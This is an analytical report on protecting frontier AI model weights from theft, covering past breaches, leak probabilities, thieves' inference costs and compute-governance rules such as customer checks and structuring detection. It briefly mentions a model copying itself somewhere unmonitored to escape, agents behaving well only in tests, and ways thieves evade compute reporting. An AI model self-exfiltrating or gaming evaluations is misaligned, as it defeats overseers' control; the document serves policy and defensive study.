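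Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) shows how slowly the facts came out. On 2 November Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small dataset, which turned out to hold only synthetic test data. On 6 November it said that customer data might be involved, and on 8 November it confirmed the full extent. The breach affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, and most of the transcripts had no label identifying whose they were. 杨 notes that Fireworks' own first bulletin, in October, had also reported no sign that anyone had touched customers' models. An announcement that no weights are missing therefore deserves less confidence in the first week than it does three months later.

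The third premise's "for years" fits some assets better than others. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that pace, a rival could match a stolen model after two years with about an eighth of the original computing, so stealing it would save the rival much less. By contrast, a description of a laboratory's physical security may stay useful to an intruder for as long as the laboratory remains in the same building.

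### Government registers

Regulators would hold copies of whatever developers file with them, and governments have a poor record of keeping such information secret. The best-known failure is the theft from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which came to light in 2015. Chinese state hackers took 22 million records and many fingerprints, according to Ladish. The records included applications for security clearances, which ask about debts, relationships and foreign contacts that a blackmailer could exploit. The CIA kept its staff records in a different database, but this did not protect its officers. Ladish explains that some of them posed as diplomats, and Chinese intelligence could identify them because they lacked the OPM records that real diplomats would have.

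The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs EDGAR, the system through which companies listed in the United States submit their financial reports. In 2016 hackers broke into the part of EDGAR that accepts test filings and found unpublished earnings results. The SEC disclosed the breach in September 2017. In January 2019 it sued a Ukrainian hacker and a group of traders, alleging that they had traded ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements and made at least $4.1 million. The stolen results were useful for trading only until the companies published them, which would have been within hours or days.

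The closest parallel to an AI register is CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool. Plants that store dangerous chemicals used it to send the government their security plans, assessments of their weak points, and the names of people to be vetted against a terrorist watchlist. A register of frontier developers' security measures and dangerous-capability tests would hold similar material. In January 2024, an intruder gained access to the tool through a flaw in a remote-access product and kept it for several days. CISA said it had encrypted the data and found no evidence that anyone had taken any, but it warned the plants that their submissions might have been exposed.

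These three cases were chosen because they went wrong, and nobody has counted the registers that have stayed secure, so the cases cannot show how often registers fail. They do show that officially designating a register confidential does not guarantee that it stays secure. The agencies involved were hardly careless or inexperienced, since CISA's job includes advising others on how to keep intruders out.

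### What a small yearly risk adds up to

When several organisations hold the same asset, at least one breach can be likely even if each organisation is unlikely to be breached. Suppose each has the same yearly chance *p* of a breach, and breaches happen independently. If *n* organisations hold the asset for *t* years, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*). With a 5% yearly chance over two years, that is 64% for ten organisations (1 − 0.95^20) and 26% for three (1 − 0.95^6).

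| Yearly chance per holder | Three holders, two years | Ten holders, two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3% | 10% |
| 1% | 6% | 18% |
| 5% | 26% | 64% |

These figures are illustrative, because nobody knows the true yearly chance of a breach for any of these assets. The results depend heavily on that chance, and also on what counts as a breach. The intrusion at Anthropic would count if the asset were customer records, but not if it were weights. If only one intrusion in ten reaches the weights, a 5% chance of intrusion means a 0.5% chance of theft. For ten holders, the chance of at least one intrusion is then 64%, but the chance of at least one theft is only 10%.

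Breaches are not independent when holders share a supplier. Suppose each of the ten holders still faces a 5% yearly chance of a breach, but three of those five percentage points come from one supplier they all use. The chance of at least one breach in two years drops to 38%, because some breaches that would have happened separately now happen together. But the chance that all ten are exposed at once rises from almost zero to about 6%. If the supplier's 3% is added to the original 5% instead, the chance of at least one breach rises slightly to 66%, and the chance that all ten are exposed at once is still about 6%.

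Which of these numbers matters depends on the asset. When ten organisations hold the same weights, one breach is as bad as ten, so a shared supplier might help if it replaced ten separate weak points. But if ten developers each store their own logs with that supplier, a single breach there could expose all ten sets. Attackers also link the risks to different targets because, as RAND points out, a state that has paid to develop a way in can reuse it at little extra cost.

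### Brundage's case against pessimism

Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* against the view that nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He concedes that attackers have many ways in and need to succeed only once. He also concedes that leading companies are at most months ahead of one another, so a company that halved its speed for security would lose the race, and perhaps its researchers too.

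Brundage's answer is to guard fewer things. Weights are unusually easy to guard because they are big. A model with a trillion parameters takes up a few terabytes, so limiting how fast data leaves a building would slow any theft. Almost nobody needs the file itself, since customers and even most researchers only need to send the model questions and read its answers. A developer could therefore keep the weights on a secure system that lets only certain kinds of traffic through. Several people would have to approve any transfer of the weights, and well-funded testers would keep trying to break in.

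Brundage points out that such protection already exists elsewhere. No terrorist has stolen and used a nuclear weapon, although the weapons must stay ready for use. The private keys behind secure internet connections would be worth billions to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe while billions of people rely on them every day. Governments and philanthropists could make good security cheaper for AI companies by funding the research and publishing designs that everyone can use.

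This is a strong argument, and the 2026 intrusions do little to refute it. Intruders mostly took business data, logs and credentials, none of which Brundage proposes to put in the vault. Brundage also expects companies to lose many of their algorithmic secrets, the techniques for building better models, because an employee can remember one and pass it on in a sentence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues agree that such insights are much harder to contain than weights, though they think companies can still reduce the risk substantially. On distillation, Brundage replies that distilled copies may fall short of the original, so some attackers will still want the weights.

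However, the comparisons are less close than they seem. The most sensitive internet keys can stay offline except during rare ceremonies, whereas a popular model's weights must be loaded on many chips all day to answer questions. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about limits on outgoing data, with some calling them incredibly useful and others calling them both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Research published in 2026 also found that compression makes weights easier to steal, so their size protects them less.

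Strong protection for model weights may well be possible, but the larger difficulty is time, since developers are training and selling models before that protection is finished. Brundage describes what companies could build, but says that what they were then doing would not keep sophisticated states from stealing the very powerful systems expected soon. One key component of such protection is confidential computing, which uses special hardware to shield weights even while a machine is running them. In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues still listed it among the most important things for the field to implement, along with a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights.

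### "Will leak" and "may leak"

The evidence does not establish that model weights will leak. Brundage could be right that a determined effort would keep the most important models safe for as long as it matters. A forecast that filings will leak is more likely to be right, at least over a decade and across many agencies, but it applies to registers in general and is little help in predicting whether any particular one will leak.

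Designing a rule as if weights may leak requires much less. Preparing for a leak is worthwhile when the chance of a leak, multiplied by the harm that preparation would avert, exceeds the cost. A measure that costs $10 million and would avert $200 million of harm after a theft is worthwhile if the chance of theft is above 5%. In the table above, the combined chance exceeds 5% for ten holders with a yearly chance of only 0.5% each, but not for three.

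The assume-breach premise does not justify every measure equally. Preparations that take little money or effort, or that also help against open-weight models, are worthwhile even if the probability of a leak is modest. A rule that burdens thousands of lawful users to guard against a theft that may never happen needs a higher probability to justify it, and its supporters should have to say roughly how high. Lawmakers avoid making that estimate when they repeat security engineers' assumption that the adversary is already inside.

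A government can plan for a leak while still trying to prevent one. Brundage wants chips that would keep the weights secret even from a thief who had one, and also wants armed guards around the chips in case that protection fails. A government that prepares for stolen weights is applying the same reasoning to the whole data centre.

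## What a thief can do with stolen weights and how much computing it takes

Whoever steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for chips and electricity to run the model. How much harm the theft can do depends partly on this running cost, which varies with what the thief wants. Getting the answer to one dangerous question might take a rented server for a day, while a government that wants an automated workforce needs thousands of chips.

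### Ord's argument that running costs devalue a theft

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that stolen weights might be losing their value. Developers had previously improved their models mainly by enlarging pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Its score on a hard mathematics test rose as OpenAI let it use more inference compute.

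A thief who copies a model's weights gets the benefit of pre-training without paying for it, but still has to pay for inference on every task. Ord supposes that training compute levels off at about the scale of GPT-4 while the inference compute used for each answer grows a hundredfold. Stealing the weights would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which was falling about fourfold a year. To use the model as widely as its developer does, the thief would have to spend much more on inference than the theft saved on training.

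Ord compares the two kinds of computing with a rule of thumb, counted in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Ord's rule counts each tenfold increase in inference as 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training, so a hundredfold increase counts as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times as much pre-training (10^1.4). The 0.7 is a middling value, since the studies Ord cites found that ten times more inference often helps as much as three to ten times more pre-training. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* provides a partial check. On three science and mathematics tests, a model without reasoning would have needed ten times more training compute to match a reasoning model of similar scale. By Ord's rule, a gain of that size should take about 27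 times more inference. The rule works best for problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming, and fails where extra inference stops helping.

The extra inference also limits how widely anyone can use the model. If each task takes 100 times more inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks, which Ord treats as having 1% as many copies. This comparison with an equally capable model that relies on pre-training alone probably overstates the gap, because a model with 25 times the pre-training would normally be larger and need more computing per task. If its size raised the computing per task fivefold, the reasoning model could handle a twentieth as many tasks as the larger model, rather than a hundredth.

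Ord softened the claim about theft in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the version that the research centre GovAI published in October 2025. The original says costly inference would lower the importance of securing weights, while the later version says it would "somewhat lower" it. Ord also added an exception for thieves who want excellent performance on a few tasks, such as finding information needed for chemical or biological weapons. These thieves don't need to run the model at scale, and if extra inference can make up for weaker training, more models can reach the level they need. They could steal an older model that is no longer closely guarded and use more inference on each task.

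### Pre-training since 2025

The supposition that pre-training had levelled off looked reasonable when Ord wrote. Developers' staff were telling reporters that models much bigger than GPT-4 had brought only modest gains. GPT-5 then used less pre-training compute than its predecessor, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* predicted a return to the earlier trend, because companies were still building data centres faster than they were enlarging their training runs.

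In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements of how well 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, predicted a fixed sample of its own code after pre-training alone. OpenAI had kept the sample out of the training data. The measure is log-perplexity, which falls as prediction improves. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the results. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, roughly seven times faster. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) sees the data as long-awaited evidence from a closed laboratory that pre-training still brings gains.

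Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs 3.5-fold a year. In *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's Mythos took around 10^27 operations to train, which is roughly in line with the long-term trend.

OpenAI's measurements cover one company's models and one kind of text, and some of the improvement may come from better data or methods. The source makes little difference to a thief, because the stolen weights include the improvement either way. Ord's argument depends on pre-training having stalled, which is no longer true. Each new leading model saves a thief more than the last one did, although a stolen copy loses value as it ages.

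Developers can also use inference to make the weights themselves more capable, by running a model with a lot of computing and distilling its best answers into a new model. Ord gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Google DeepMind trained by repeating this cycle. It reached a rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves, which takes a lot of inference. Without any search it still reached 3,055, so a thief with the weights and hardly any computing would have had a professional-level player.

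### A running cost that falls

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), a reply to Ord's wider work on inference costs, estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. For example, in April 2025 a small OpenAI reasoning model needed about 43 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the overall cost fell about threefold in eight months. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) also found a fast decline, but they warn that developers achieved much of the recent progress on tests by using more expensive models.

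A thief would get only part of this saving. Cheaper chips and better software make an old model cheaper to run, but much of the decline comes from newer models that need fewer tokens, and the thief has only the old one. The thief could still distil the stolen model into a smaller one, but Epoch AI notes that models made this way tend to be more brittle and that their test scores may overstate their abilities.

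It is also unclear how much of the rise in inference is a burden. An AI uses more inference to write a whole program than to write a few lines, but a person would take longer over the program too. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* counts only a rise in cost relative to what a human would charge as inference scaling. This is the right comparison for a thief who wants cheap labour. If a stolen model uses 100 times more computing on work that would take a person 100 times longer, its cost relative to human labour is unchanged.

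### How many agents a thousand chips can run

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. A thief with 1,000 chips in servers of eight has 125 servers. If each server can run 100 agents at once, the thief can run 12,500 agents. If each task then takes 100 times more inference, the same chips can complete only as many tasks as 125 agents could before.

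Recent tests allow a better estimate than the figure of 100 agents per server. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced in June 2026. The benchmark replays recorded coding sessions, some of them 200 turns long, and adds agents until the system can no longer serve them all fast enough. NVIDIA gives results per chip for its H200 and its newer GB300, which works in racks of 72. In a separate test, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports 384 simultaneous sessions on eight B300 chips and 196 on eight B200s. All the tests used DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model.

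| Chips | Agents per chip | Agents on 1,000 chips | The same with 100 times the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1.4 | 1,400 | 14 |
| Assumed above | 12.5 | 12,500 | 125 |
| B200 | 24.5 | 24,500 | 245 |
| B300 | 48 | 48,000 | 480 |
| GB300 | 57.5 | 57,500 | 575 |

The rows are only roughly comparable. The H200 and GB300 figures are maximums at a required minimum speed (20 tokens a second for Artificial Analysis, 30 for NVIDIA). The B200 and B300 figures are loads that SemiAnalysis chose to test. Artificial Analysis set up the H200 system without NVIDIA's help and cautions that it may have more room for improvement. A stolen frontier model could also need more computing than DeepSeek's. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders know little about how closed models are built.

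Even so, a thief with GB300s can run 41 times as many agents as one with the same number of H200s, which would offset much of a hundredfold rise in inference. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that pace, it would grow a hundredfold in about three years.

The last column also understates how many agents a thief could run under present conditions. Artificial Analysis recorded the sessions with reasoning switched on, so the 57,500 agents are already doing a good deal of compute-intensive reasoning. The figure of 575 assumes that each agent does 100 times more.

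The computing needed also depends on the length of the task. An agent builds up a history as it works, and the model has to take account of that history whenever it writes something new. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips could write 20 billion tokens a second in reply to requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million in reply to requests of 128,000. The chips that could run one agent on a long task could therefore answer many short questions instead.

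### Running costs beside training costs

Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's Meselson Center and whose team produced RAND's 2024 study of weight security, considers the computing needed to run a large language model negligible. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), Nevo said that running one usually costs less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens. Training Gemini Ultra, by contrast, had cost nearly $200 million, not counting staff and infrastructure.

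Ord and Nevo disagree less than they seem to, because Ord is describing a thief who runs the model as widely as its developer does. Nevo's figure comes to $5 per million tokens, so a thief who used a million tokens a day would spend less than $2,000 a year. But Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, according to a report that Epoch AI cites. At the same price, that would cost $300 million, more than it cost to train Gemini Ultra.

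Prices have since fallen, which strengthens Nevo's case. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* gives a cost of $0.009 per million tokens. At that price, Meta's month would cost about $540,000. The two prices aren't strictly comparable, because the newer one counts the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes, and assumes that a very large company owns the chips. A thief who rented chips would pay more, and running a larger model would add to the cost. But the gap between the two prices is so wide that running costs alone are unlikely to deter anyone able to steal a frontier model.

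### Harms that need scale and harms that do not

Some harms grow with the number of copies of the model a thief can run, while others need only one good answer. A thief who wants to replace a large workforce needs many agents working every day, and if each task takes more inference, the same computing power completes fewer tasks. Mass surveillance works the same way, since each additional person watched adds text or video to process.

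AI research is probably the use of stolen weights that needs the most computing. A laboratory that stole a better model to speed up its own research would have to run it for every researcher, and would need more chips for the experiments. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling roughly every month. Ord's argument applies well to a thief with this aim.

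A state may be able to supply that much computing. Epoch AI estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which has the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Horinger would therefore have the equivalent of about 105,000 H100s, roughly a hundred times as many chips as in the example above. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the leading developers' combined share of the world's AI computing capacity at probably under half, though export controls and customer checks may keep a thief from renting the rest.

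Sustained hacking campaigns also need scale, but less than one might expect. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, hackers thought to have worked for Russia's foreign intelligence service used a software update to install backdoors in 18,000 organisations. They then targeted more than 200 of these more closely, and Nevo points out that a person controlled each of those intrusions by hand, so a shortage of skilled labour may have limited the campaign. Even after a hundredfold rise in inference, a thousand GB300s could run 575 agents, or nearly three for each of 200 targets, which might support a campaign of that size. A thousand H200s could run only 14 agents, which would be too few. This assumes that an agent can do the work of a trained intruder, which the coding benchmark doesn't test.

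A single dangerous answer takes very little computing. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes. Each chip in a GB300 rack has about 288 gigabytes of memory, by Epoch AI's figures, so two chips could just hold the model and a server of eight would have plenty of room. If an ordinary answer takes 10,000 tokens, one with 100 times as much reasoning would take a million. Generating those would take about nine hours at 30 tokens a second and cost $5 at Nevo's price. The same hundredfold increase would shrink a workforce of agents to 1% of its size, but a thief who needs only one answer could get it by waiting overnight.

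Someone with a design for a pathogen still needs a laboratory, materials and skill to turn it into a weapon, and a government may do better to intervene there than in the thief's supply of chips. But the design might be worth having even if it took a week of computing to produce, and seizing the server afterward would achieve little.

### Puri's simulated campaigns

Fraud and propaganda seem to belong with the harms that need scale, since they reach large numbers of people. In *Small models, big threats*, Prateek Puri of RAND (2026) tested how much computing they take. He began by collecting test results for more than 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard. For each date, he recorded the sizes of the smaller models among those that beat a given average score on six tests. The size needed to score 35% fell about tenfold in a year.

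Puri then modelled campaigns on real ones, among them a botnet that spread disinformation about Brexit and a business email fraud that cost a company millions of dollars. He broke each campaign into the text, images and audio it required, and measured the computing needed to generate each piece with an AI model. Since nobody knows how long the posts or voice messages would be, he ran the calculation many times with different values. Ten V100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2017, were enough for the upper estimate of every campaign. He says that somebody could buy such a cluster on eBay for a few thousand dollars.

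The Brexit campaign consisted of only about 50,000 to 100,000 posts. Because a campaign can reach a whole country with so little text, the number of people a harm affects is a poor guide to how much computing it takes. Puri accepts that scale makes some threats more severe, such as swarms of automated drones.

The simulations measured the cost of producing the material but did not test whether it would fool anyone. Puri assumed models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and he concedes that nobody has fully proved that models this small can carry out the campaigns. He cites some evidence suggesting they can, including an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter model was more politically persuasive than a human control group. The leaderboard results are weaker evidence, because developers may tune models to do well on the tests, and the best model on the list scored only 52%. None of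 the simulations covered biological weapons or breaking into well-defended networks.

Puri's study also implies, though he does not discuss this, that a fraudster gains little by stealing a frontier model, because anyone can already download the small models used in the study. Stolen weights are most useful for causing harms that open models can't yet support, and that advantage lasts only until open models catch up.

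### Motives for theft

Dave Banerjee's short post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, which he describes as hastily written, lists the reasons someone might steal a frontier model. The last column below is an inference from the figures above.

| Motive | Banerjee's view | Computing the thief needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the public access to the model | Unprofitable, because the developer can undercut the thief | A great deal |
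| Learn how the developer builds models | The weights reveal little beyond the model's architecture | Little |
| Remove the safeguards and misuse the model | Possible uses include surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development | Little for one answer, a great deal for surveillance |
| Sell the weights to a state | Might fetch over $100 million, but probably worth less if open models are close behind | None for the seller |
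| Use a model before its release | Valuable if it speeds up AI research | A great deal |
| Escape, where the thief is the model itself | A model with goals of its own might copy itself somewhere unmonitored | At least a server |
| Publish the weights on principle | Very unlikely | None |

Ord's argument applies best to thieves who want to sell access, and Banerjee thinks they would make no money anyway. It also applies to a state that wants a research tool, but such a state may have the chips and be willing to pay. Running costs are no obstacle to someone who sells or publishes the weights, since other people will pay for the computing.

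Nevo worries most about misuse. A thief can train away the model's refusals. Rodriguez asked whether stolen weights lose their value once a better model comes out. Nevo replied that this is relevant to competition between countries, although a theft might still put a country years ahead of where it would have been. But a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer releases a better one.

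The thief's motive also affects how likely the developer is to discover the theft. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase. If a suspicious service appeared online, the developer could enter the phrase to see whether the service was running its model. This would expose a thief who sold access or published the weights, but not one who asked the model a few questions on a private server.

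## Rules on inference compute and the size of deployments

A thief who wants to run thousands of copies of a stolen model needs chips, and many thieves would have to rent them. Governments could therefore regulate how models are run, and these rules would keep some force after the weights leaked. Existing thresholds apply to training instead. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that neither threshold imposes any duty on inference.

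A developer can exploit that gap. In Ansari's example, an ability that takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers immediately might take perhaps only 10^24 in one that reasons at length. By Ord's rule of thumb, making up for 100 times less training would take about 720 times more inference per answer. A thief can avoid the threshold more easily, because stealing a model involves no training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) recommends that regulators monitor inference compute as well as data and new algorithms, while keeping the burden on large companies rather than users.

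Two kinds of company could do the monitoring. A model host, such as OpenAI, runs a model on its own servers and sends customers the answers. A cloud provider rents out machines that customers can use to run whatever they like. Google and Amazon do both. Someone who already has a model's weights needs only a cloud provider to run it, so duties imposed on model hosts will mostly not affect them.

### Customer checks

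Under a know-your-customer rule, a cloud provider must establish who a customer is, and who owns it if it is a company, before renting out a large number of chips. The provider refuses anyone the law excludes, keeps a record of the rest, and checks again if a customer's orders change. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes that providers also record what customers intend to do and how their use changes over time. One author belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, and the paper mainly aims to make such a halt enforceable.

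Providers already know their customers' names, billing addresses, card details, internet addresses and device identifiers, according to *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026). These details show who pays for an account, but not who controls the company behind it.

None of this lets a provider detect that a customer's model is stolen. Seferis and Fist note that providers do not collect customers' code or data, because that would violate their privacy. The check therefore stops a thief only if the provider would refuse the thief because of who they are, or if the thief is unwilling to give a name. It can't stop someone who has taken over an honest customer's account, because the provider will see the honest customer's valid documents.

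The records become more useful once a theft is discovered. Investigators could check which customers had rented enough memory since the theft to hold the model. Providers already measure the traffic entering their data centres, so investigators could also look for the upload, which might be about 500 gigabytes. Many innocent customers upload open-weight models of similar size, so the search would only produce a list of suspects.

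### US law at the end of 2026

The Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to chips on 16 November 2026 (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The rule would restrict the kind of access that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, is suspected of selling to Chinese companies (McQue, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026). It also set new export requirements for five countries, including Brazil (Radar Digital, *US restricts remote access to AI chips and data centers*, 2026).

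Chip suppliers must obtain the licences, and data centres need to know only whether a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a listed country. A criminal group that rents chips through a company with no tie to a listed country could pass this test, regardless of which model it planned to run.

A narrower measure, the Cloud Security Act, is before Congress. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it on 26 June 2026, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS. The bill would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department but would not require them to, so a provider could legally stay silent to keep a customer. Neither the rule nor the bill requires every cloud provider to identify every large customer.

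### Records and reports of large workloads

A reporting duty would require providers to tell a regulator about the largest jobs on their machines. Seferis and Fist describe what a provider can record without looking inside a job: the chips ordered, how long they run, the traffic between machines, the traffic in and out of the data centre, and the energy used. Some providers also record how busy each chip is. Providers would report the largest jobs to a central body, using customer identifiers that need not be legal names.

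Model hosts can measure usage in finer detail. Ansari finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all record how many tokens each request uses because they bill for them. A regulator could therefore require token totals without anyone installing new equipment. If a model were stolen, though, only a cloud provider's records could cover use of the stolen copy.

A threshold for inference compute is hard to set. A thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second could reach 10^24 operations in about 12 days, but would need more than three years to reach the 10^26 in the old executive order. That order also covered data centres capable of 10^20 operations a second, which would take 100,000 such chips. A thief could run tens of thousands of agents on a thousand GB300s and stay far below both of the order's thresholds, so an inference threshold has to be much lower than the ones lawmakers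 have written for training.

The threshold also has to change over time. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney's *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of a unit of inference fell by 90% in 18 months. If a law required reports from customers who spend more than $1 million a month, and costs kept falling at that rate, then 18 months later a thief could buy ten times as much inference without being reported. Counting chips has the same weakness, since a GB300 can run about 41 times as many agents as an H200. Counting tokens treats a small model's output like a large one's. Whichever unit the law uses, somebody needs the power to revise the threshold every year or so.

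### Splitting a workload across accounts

If providers had to report any customer who rents more than 500 chips, a thief who wanted 1,000 could open ten accounts, perhaps with different providers, and rent 100 chips through each, so that no account reached the threshold. Money launderers similarly split large deposits into small ones, which bankers call structuring.

Seferis and Fist devised a method to detect structuring in training runs. A first program compares each job with three thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. It labels a job "training" if the job exceeds all three and "potentially training" if it exceeds only one or two. The threshold for total operations is low, about 10^24 where the legal limit is 10^26, so that the program can still detect the pieces of a larger run.

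A second program adds together a customer's suspicious jobs that ran one after another, as well as those that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the total passes the legal limit, or the pace would let the customer finish a frontier model within a few years, the regulator inspects. Disguising a job as a weather simulation doesn't help, because fake activity can only add to the measurements.

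Seferis and Fist reason through these evasions one by one but do not test the programs on real workloads. They identify one way to beat the method: training the pieces almost independently, with hardly any data passing between them. Researchers have cut this traffic about 500-fold in experiments, though only with small models on four servers of eight chips each. Seferis and Fist argue that even a thousandfold cut would probably leave a visible pattern in a frontier run.

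Seferis and Fist's paper covers only training, and the exception there is the normal case for inference, because copies of a model that answer separate questions don't need to exchange anything. A thousand GB300s spread over ten accounts can run the same 57,500 agents as a thousand in one account. If the agents do work together, they can send short messages, which take far less traffic than training updates. Seferis and Fist also assume that fewer than ten providers can support a frontier training run, but many more could rent out a hundred chips.

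The customer's identity can still connect the ten accounts. The second program starts from that identity, so it fails if the thief has set up ten companies with ten nominal owners. Setting them up takes some effort, and each false company is another chance of discovery. If each had a 10% chance of failing the provider's checks, and the failures were independent, the chance that at least one of the ten failed would be 65%. Better customer checks therefore help the regulator more against split inference than cleverer traffic analysis does.

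### Duties that grow with the deployment

Under a single threshold, a customer just above it has the same duties as the largest laboratory. Tiered duties would increase as a customer's deployment grew. Model hosts already sort customers this way for commercial reasons. According to Ansari, Anthropic's lowest tier allows 50 requests a minute and its Tier 4 allows 4,000, while OpenAI opens higher tiers to customers as they pay more.

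The ladder below applies the idea to rented chips. Its steps are hypothetical, but the agent numbers come from the DeepSeek tests described earlier.

| Chips one customer rents | What a thief could run | Possible duty on the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 | One long piece of reasoning, or about 384 agents on B300s | Confirm the customer's identity and keep payment records |
| 9 to 1,000 | Up to 57,500 agents on GB300s | Establish who owns the customer and keep monthly totals |
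| More than 1,000 | A larger automated workforce or a research programme | Report to the regulator, record the stated purpose and allow inspection |

The duties fall on the provider because someone who steals a model won't file reports. A developer could have its own duties that grew with its number of users, such as more frequent testing, but the regulator would learn nothing from them about a stolen copy. The bottom step is deliberately weak, because tightening it would burden every small business that rents a server and still do little about harms that need only one good answer from a model.

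### Measuring autonomy instead

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, gives four reasons why inference compute is a poor measure for regulating advanced agents:

1. Researchers know much less about how ability grows with inference than about how it grows with training, and the answer varies with the task, the model and the method.
2. Several people can run the same agent in parallel, perhaps without knowing of each other. The more of them there are, the likelier it is that one agent finds a disastrous shortcut.
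3. It is unclear where one run of inference ends, because an agent can store its results for another agent to use later.
4. An agent that keeps learning can train itself to do in one step what once took a long search, so it needs less inference for the same ability.

Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take before a human steps in. The count would cover actions with outside effects, such as calls to other software, and could leave out the tokens an agent writes while reasoning. If there is good evidence that every sequence of, say, 99 actions carries a very low risk, regulators would allow 100. For agents that work together, the limit would apply to their combined actions. Developers would file a list of permitted actions, the limit, how actions count towards it, and the evidence from shorter sequences. The agent would keep its own count and shut down at the limit.

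One advantage is that an agent's actions are easier to observe than their effects on the world. But Osogami warns that an agent may behave well only in tests, or only until a certain date. That possibility weakens the evidence from shorter sequences. Osogami has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance, and concedes that malicious users will find ways around the limit.

The proposal is meant to prevent human extinction by agents that escape control. It is less suited to countering theft, because a thief controls the software around a stolen model and can delete the counter. However, the four objections are somewhat weaker when the aim is to counter theft. The amount of computing an agent does tells regulators little about how dangerous it is, but regulators looking for someone running many copies of a stolen model need to know roughly how many chips each customer has. The objection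 about parallel use still applies in full, since it describes the same problem as split accounts.

### Hardware that needs a key

A lock can be on the model or on the chip, and the two behave very differently after a theft.

To lock a model, the developer stores its weights only in encrypted form. Before a machine runs the model, its chip sends a signed statement, called an attestation, proving that the chip is genuine and is running approved code. The holder of the key checks the statement and releases the key into a sealed area of the chip, where the weights are decrypted and used and which even the machine's owner cannot see into. Gekker and colleagues note that a developer could then run a closed model on hardware it doesn't own, such as a customer's servers, without losing control of the weights. Al Ramiah and colleagues would give the key to an outside body, so that nobody could release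 a model or move it to other machines without that body's approval.

A thief who copies the encrypted file can't use it, so this comes closer than ordinary encrypted storage to making stolen weights worthless. But the protection lasts only while every readable copy stays inside the sealed area. A thief who breaks into that area, or takes the weights from a training cluster that never had one, can run them on any suitable chip. Gekker and colleagues report that current work focuses on inference, although training systems hold equally sensitive material. The field also lacks a common format for attestations, and investigators struggle to respond to incidents when they can't inspect the sealed area.

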